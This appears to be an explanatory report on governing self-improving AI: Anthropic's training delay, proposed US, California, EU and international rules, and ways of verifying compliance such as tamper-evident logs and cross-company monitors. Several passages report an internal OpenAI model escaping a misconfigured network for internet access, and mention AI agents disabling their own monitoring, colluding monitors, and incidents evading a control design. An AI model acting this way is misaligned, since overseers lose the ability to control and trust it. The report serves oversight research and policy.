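The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, about 6% of the delay's length (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

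The group uses a computer model of AI progress in which research speed depends on people, AI and the computing power available for experiments. The group compares when AI would reach certain milestones with and without a measure. The results are medians of wide distributions, so the true effects could be much smaller or larger.

The low figure rests mainly on the assumption that other research continues. While pretraining is on hold, researchers can still look for better algorithms and use the freed-up chips for experiments or for further training of existing models. They can apply whatever they have found when pretraining begins in January. Lifland's group thinks its model slightly underestimates the delay.

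The same group expects more from waiting periods:

| Waiting period for each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model. It also becomes more restrictive as AI speeds up research. A 14-day wait takes up about 8% of the cycle if a new generation arrives every six months, but a third if one arrives every six weeks. The total delay is smaller than the sum of the waits, because researchers can use the previous model during each wait.

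These estimates depend on generous assumptions. The figures for 14 days assume that Anthropic's experiment continues throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research. Those for 60 to 90 days assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Amodei's proposal would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities". Under that rule, a company could make ten small improvements, none of them significant on its own, and never have to wait. The remedy is to compare each version with a fixed reference, which would also have helped with the brain tumour model. Here, the reference would be the last model that completed a wait.

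Anthropic's stated aim in delaying training was better security and alignment, so the delay can be worthwhile even if it has little effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. It achieves that aim if Anthropic would otherwise have trained the model with weaker protection. But it should not count as a significant slowdown in AI research.

### Can companies hold themselves back?

The companies' best argument for voluntary limits is that they can take effect faster than laws. In his June essay, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Anthropic committed in September 2026 to admitting outside evaluators and had begun working with them by the end of November. By comparison, the EU's requirements for hiring software will apply in December 2027, more than three years after the AI Act became law. A company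 can also try a 14-day wait, find out what goes wrong and revise the rule the next month, which would give lawmakers some experience to draw on.

Amodei adds that good practices spread through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When people accept a job at Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz also reports, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that senior people at both OpenAI and Anthropic signed a letter asking for the means to control the pace of AI development.

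Competition is the main reason to doubt that such limits will hold. Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) reports Anthropic's view that a pause by one company would only "change who the front-runner is". A commenter on StanislavKrym's post explains why a cautious company might refuse to stop alone. If things have an 80% chance of going well when it builds the technology first, and a 60% chance when a competitor does, letting the competitor go first lowers the chance of a good outcome.

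But every company can use this reasoning. If three companies each believe they are the most careful, none of them stops, and at least two are wrong. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects that by trying to stay ahead, Anthropic also encourages others to race towards more powerful AI. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy.

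Investors are a less certain obstacle. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar David Karpf (2026) argued in September that Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests cannot be aligned, and pointed out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public share sale. But Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when it announced the training delay, less than two weeks after they began trading (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Investors evidently did not mind a six-week delay, but they might react differently to one that lasted a year and let a competitor take the lead.

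Karpf also rejects the comparison between METR and bank supervisors, because the supervisors are backed by government penalties. American bank supervisors rely heavily on guidance they cannot enforce, but they can still act if a bank lends unsafely, whereas METR can only publish its opinion. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations. This gives it less reason than a paid auditor to please the company, but it still needs the company's permission to see anything.

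Outsiders cannot tell how much the training delay slowed Anthropic. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. The evaluators inside Anthropic could settle this if they saw the original schedule and were free to report what was in it. Anthropic also decides alone whether security and alignment have reached the standard it set for itself. The evaluators could publicly state their own judgment on this before pretraining starts in January.

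## Proposed laws on self-improving AI

A law could bind every AI company at once, and no company could rewrite it because a competitor was catching up. But lawmakers have to define recursive self-improvement before they can restrict it, and the people proposing such laws disagree on the definition.

### What counts as self-improvement

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for a federal law, counts any AI development that AI speeds up as self-improvement. OpenAI already sees early signs of self-improvement in this sense. In *How to govern self-improving AI*, Ginns, Preston and Murray (2026) use the term only for a system that proposes, implements, evaluates and integrates changes to itself or its successor without human involvement. They do not know whether or when such a system will exist.

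Krystal Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American non-profit, separates routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and asks which configurations call for stronger safeguards. The configuration matters because one model can do routine or risky work, depending on what a company lets it control. The four steps that Ginns and colleagues name can be used to sort some examples:

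| Example | Who proposes a change | Who carries it out | Who evaluates it | Who puts it into use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistant that writes a data filter | Person | AI | Person | Person |
| Agent that runs experiments overnight | Person | AI | AI and person | Person |
| Agent that selects changes to training | AI | AI | AI | Person or AI |
| System that trains and releases its successor | AI | AI | AI | AI |

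OpenAI's definition covers all four if they speed up the work. The narrow definition clearly covers only the last. The agent that selects training changes is difficult to classify because its status depends on what people do with its selections. If an engineer glances at a list of 40 changes each morning and clicks "accept", the company falls outside the narrow definition because a person is involved, even though the agent has made every real decision.

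*Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) distinguishes bounded improvements from those that improve the process for finding further improvements. An agent that makes a single training run cheaper has made a bounded improvement, while one that finds a better way for later agents to choose their experiments has improved the process. An inspector would often struggle to tell the two apart. A better data filter, for example, improves the current model and also every later model whose developers use it.

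Lorica therefore doubts that a ban would prohibit anything clear, since it might or might not apply to a coding agent that improves the software used for training, or to an agent that runs experiments and picks the best results. This is a good objection to any law that simply bans "recursive self-improvement". The broad definition would forbid much of the ordinary programming at AI companies, and a click would be enough for a company to escape a law that used the narrow one.

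The objection is weaker against a law that restricts something an inspector can observe. A law could bar a company from training a successor system until a named person approves the plan, or limit the computing power used for research. Regulators would not have to decide whether the work is recursive self-improvement. The most ambitious American proposals take roughly this approach.

### Three proposals in Congress

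None of the three main federal proposals is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them as they stood on 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
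|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What a model must pass | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards, with tests before internal or external use |
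| Limits on the pace of progress | No direct limit | No direct limit | The regulator could limit growth in capabilities or in what goes into development |

The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill in July 2026. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, that version defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting both the original training and any later substantial modification. Retraining can therefore bring a model under the law. If a company used 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and 3 × 10²⁵ to modify it substantially, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶, just over the threshold. In this bill, substantial modification adds to a model's operation count, whereas in EU law it determines whether an update creates a new system.

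The July version would also have covered models that a company had not released. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* describes emergency orders that would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model, even one in internal use. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, developers would have had 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and three of the four kinds of incident could be reportable without any harm. That matters for self-improvement because, if a model escaped its controls, a regulator would want to hear about it before the model hurt anyone. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the July bill as pending in committee, and Trahan has since revised it without its original Republican co-sponsor.

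Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as a full licensing system that would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. In September, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions. Approval before release would protect customers, but, like Anthropic's release pause, it would let a company keep using a new model to build the next one.

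The SAFE AI Act would close that gap by requiring tests before internal use. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November. They published a draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties.

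According to Hashim and colleagues, this is the first bill to deal directly with recursive self-improvement. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, require companies to set and respect "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". CAISI could also require specified levels of "meaningful human oversight", which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

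A limit on capabilities might allow a company's best score on a set of tests to rise by no more than 10 points in six months. This is close to what people worry about, but a company learns the score only after training the model, and some tests have become too easy to distinguish between the strongest models. A limit on inputs might allow the computing power used for training to no more than double in a year. CAISI could check this in advance, but a company that found better algorithms could still make rapid progress within the limit.

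The draft's main weakness is its timetable. The emergency powers would apply almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed the law in March 2027, companies would not have to meet most of its requirements until September 2028.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported in September that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, that Senator Josh Hawley had his own safety bill, and that no vote was expected soon on any of the senators' proposals.

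### California's proposal to limit research

California state senator Josh Becker introduced a bill on 8 December 2026 that would limit the pace of AI research more directly. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain the bill's two main rules, which would apply from April 2027 to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research. They support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, but also describe its faults in detail.

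One rule would cap the share of a company's computing power that goes into frontier research, including training, experiments and AI agents that do research. The bill does not yet give the percentage. If it were 40%, a company with 100 units of computing power could use 40 for research. If the company then added 50 units to serve customers, its research limit would rise to 60, so companies could expand their research by expanding their business. Only companies already over the cap would have to cut back immediately.

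The other rule is a waiting period, like the one Anthropic is trying voluntarily. A company could not use a frontier model to automate frontier research until a set time after the model's parameters last changed. During that time, the company could still train and evaluate the model, sell access to it, and use it for safety and security.

Under this rule, the waiting period restarts each time a model's parameters change. With a wait of 60 days, a model finished on 1 June could begin research on 31 July. If the company updated its parameters on 20 July, the updated version would have to wait until 18 September. A model that learned online could never do this work, so the company would need to keep a frozen copy for research. New notes or tools would not restart the waiting period, although they too can make an agent less safe.

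Lifland and colleagues are most worried about an exemption for models trained with less than 10²⁵ operations. If better methods made training five times as efficient, a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations could match an older one that took 4.5 × 10²⁵. A company could use the newer model for research at once, while the law held back another model that was no more capable. It could also let a start-up do the research with its newest model, and then benefit from the results.

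A related idea is that companies should offer a model to the public for three to nine months before using it for research. Lorica doubts this idea for a different reason: public use may not reveal what a model would do with access to a company's research tools and training systems. A waiting period under the California bill would have the same limitation unless the company or an outside evaluator used the time to test the model with that access in a controlled setting.

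### Laws that already reach AI inside a company

An AI model can cause trouble outside the company that developed it even if the company has never released it, and a law that applies only when a company sells a model would miss such incidents. Lorica recounts that in September 2026 an internal OpenAI model exploited a badly configured network to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards.

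California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers internal use. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally gets around their oversight. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of such risks, and they may not punish employees who report serious dangers. But each company writes its own framework, and the law does not forbid automated research or specify how much human approval it needs.

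The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also enacted laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. These laws have influenced federal drafts. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that one draft required publishing a framework that covered decisions about internal use, a requirement that closely followed the state laws.

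EU law is less clear. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, to assess and reduce those risks and to report serious incidents. Recital 97 says these models should always meet the relevant obligations, but it also excludes models that a company uses solely for research, development and prototyping before putting them on the market. The duties therefore probably don't cover a model that a company uses for six months to help build its successor, before any customer has access to it. If the company later sells the model, the duties apply from then on.

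Even where the duties apply, companies may disagree about what they must report. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software, and has not disclosed whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The paper attributes this partly to uncertainty about the scope of the duty and recommends a broader reading. The Act defines a serious incident by its harm, such as a death or serious damage to property, so an agent that disabled its own monitoring but did no damage might not count.

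California's law currently gives a government the clearest view of AI that a company uses only for its own research, but the state mostly sees what the company chooses to assess.

### The Manchester Compact and earlier calls

International rules would matter because a company can move its research abroad and a country may refuse to slow down alone. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In the speech, which the Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks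 and beneficial use.

The compact is still a plan for negotiations, and Britain has not shown that other countries will accept it. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so if the negotiations stall, Britain could have neither an international agreement nor a law of its own.

Scientists had asked for a firmer limit earlier. In Beijing in March 2024, participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or "improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". In September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026, and gave a similar restriction on self-improvement as one example.

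The Beijing wording is stricter than a rule requiring only approval, because it also requires assistance. An engineer who clicked "accept" on 40 training changes would have approved them without assisting in any of them. But the statement does not specify how much assistance is enough, so an international inspector would face the same problem as an American one.

### What an inspector could verify

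Computing power is the easiest to measure from outside. A regulator can check the amount a company reports against records of its chip purchases and the electricity its data centres use. Countries that do not trust each other could also track where advanced chips go. But a company can use the same chips to serve customers in the afternoon and run experiments at night, so it is harder to verify how it divides its computing power than how much it has.

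Lifland and colleagues point out that SB 27 lets each developer choose how to count operations and which chips to assign to which work, so a company could pick the methods that make its research share look smallest. Independent verification of the companies' reports would start only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap takes effect.

Training logs could show what the computing power was used for, provided that the AI doing the research cannot write or alter them. In the design that Ginns and colleagues propose, that AI can act only through a gateway, which is ordinary software that records every action and can stop it. A copy of the record goes outside the company. The record is tamper-evident, so later changes leave traces. Commonly, each entry in such a record includes a fingerprint of the entry before it. Someone who altered an old entry would have to recalculate all the later ones,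 and the record would then no longer match the outside copy.

Such a log covers only what passes through the gateway, but an inspector could look for unlogged work by comparing the log with the company's computing records. Suppose a company's chips ran for a total of 10 million hours in a month, and its research logs and customer records together account for 9.2 million. The other 800,000 hours may have an innocent explanation, such as failed jobs, but the company should be able to account for them.

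Ginns and colleagues would always require a person to approve the creation of a successor, and would require a written case before an AI researcher changed the training process or the tests for the next model. Approvals are easy to record but also easy to fake. An inspector can confirm that somebody signed, when they did so and what material they had. To find out whether the person understood the case, the inspector could ask them to explain it, or test them with a deliberately faulty proposal, as a bank might test its reviewers.

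Employees can reveal what is missing from the records, for instance that managers expect them to approve every change within a minute. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticised the July version of the act for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. SB 27 would require companies to publish surveys of how much AI speeds up their employees' work. But employees' testimony will probably become less useful as research becomes more automated, because fewer people will know what the systems are doing.

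These methods suit the various proposals to different degrees:

| Proposal | Easier to verify | Harder to verify |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Whether a company reported a known incident on time | Incidents that the company did not notice or record |
| MONITOR Act | Whether the released model is the approved one | What the model did inside the company before approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Total computing power, and whether tests came before internal use | Growth in capabilities, and whether human oversight is meaningful |
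| California's SB 27 | When a model's parameters last changed | How much computing power went into research |
| Manchester Compact | Whether a country requires disclosure and independent checks | Whether people really remain in control |

The SAFE AI Act draft has the advantage of placing evaluators inside the companies, where they could check records against each other and question staff. The MONITOR Act's check is the most precise, since a fingerprint can prove that two models are identical, but its scope is narrower. In either case, the government needs people who can do the work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's proposal, warns that measures of recursive self-improvement and a system of certified assessors do not yet exist and will take years to build.

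### Prohibition, licences or existing law

People who want to prohibit self-improving AI can point out that ordinary regulation depends on conditions that may disappear. Ginns and colleagues, who do not rely on a ban, name three: people can understand the work, it moves at a pace they can follow, and somebody is accountable for it. If AI research no longer met these conditions, a regulator that waited for proof of harm might learn of the danger too late to act. Rollback would be little help if the system controlled its own withdrawal. A ban also does not require anyone to develop a reliable test for a dangerous model before the model exists.

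A temporary pause on all improvements to the most capable models would avoid the problem of defining self-improvement, because it would apply whether people or AI made the improvements. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* lists such a pause as the simplest of four options, with internal models also covered, and argues that the US government could already order companies to slow down with little preparation. But a pause would also stop useful and harmless improvements, such as reducing the medical errors a model makes.

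Getting other countries to join is the harder problem. Ginns and colleagues argue that a moratorium works only if every leading developer in every major jurisdiction joins it and others can verify that they comply, and they see no such agreement in sight. A national pause could still be worthwhile if the country was far enough ahead, or if it used the time to negotiate, but its competitors might catch up sooner than it expected.

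Licensed progress would let research continue while requiring evidence at each step. Ginns and colleagues have worked out in some detail how this might operate:

1. Before a project starts, human researchers sort the AI's expected actions by risk. Routine work can go ahead at full speed.
2. A monitoring model from the same company checks every action before it happens.
3. A monitor from a different company checks samples of routine actions and must approve everything else. It reports to an independent panel, which can go directly to a government body.
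4. Any monitor can freeze the work immediately, but only a person on the outside panel can restart it.

The design uses another company's monitor because two models from the same developer may share blind spots or even collude. A company would therefore have to show its most valuable research to a competitor's model, which few would do unless a law made them. Ginns and colleagues applied the design to five hypothetical incidents, each based on behaviour that AI systems had shown in experiments, and it stopped three before they took effect. They proposed the design themselves and tested it only on paper, so a working version might do worse. Even in this exercise, two of the five incidents got past the first defences, which is a good reason to keep copies of earlier models and a way to shut the system down.

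Those who prefer existing law can argue that harm usually happens in a particular use, and that a regulator who knows that use will judge it best. Lorica considers an AI catastrophe unlikely, is cautious about new regulation, and would by default apply existing laws to AI in each industry. An aviation authority already decides whether an aircraft may use a retrained model, and a bank must already explain why it refused a loan, however it built its model. This approach needs no definition of recursive self-improvement. It also avoids basing rules on forecasts that may prove wrong, and avoids compliance costs that large companies could afford more easily than small ones.

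But industry regulators act when somebody sells or uses a product, so existing law can handle many products of self-improving AI but not the process that creates them. EASA, the FDA and bank examiners would never see a model that only designs training runs at an AI company. Lorica accepts that some rules should apply to the companies themselves, and supports requirements for secure training, monitoring of agents, incident reports and independent evaluators with access to internal models.

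Licensing looks like the most workable of the three proposals, if the licence covers internal use and someone outside the project must approve a successor system before its training begins. It would still fail if the law took effect before assessors were available, because companies would then in effect be approving themselves. Meanwhile, Hashim and colleagues report that a White House group called the SI Force has told developers of the most advanced models to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026.
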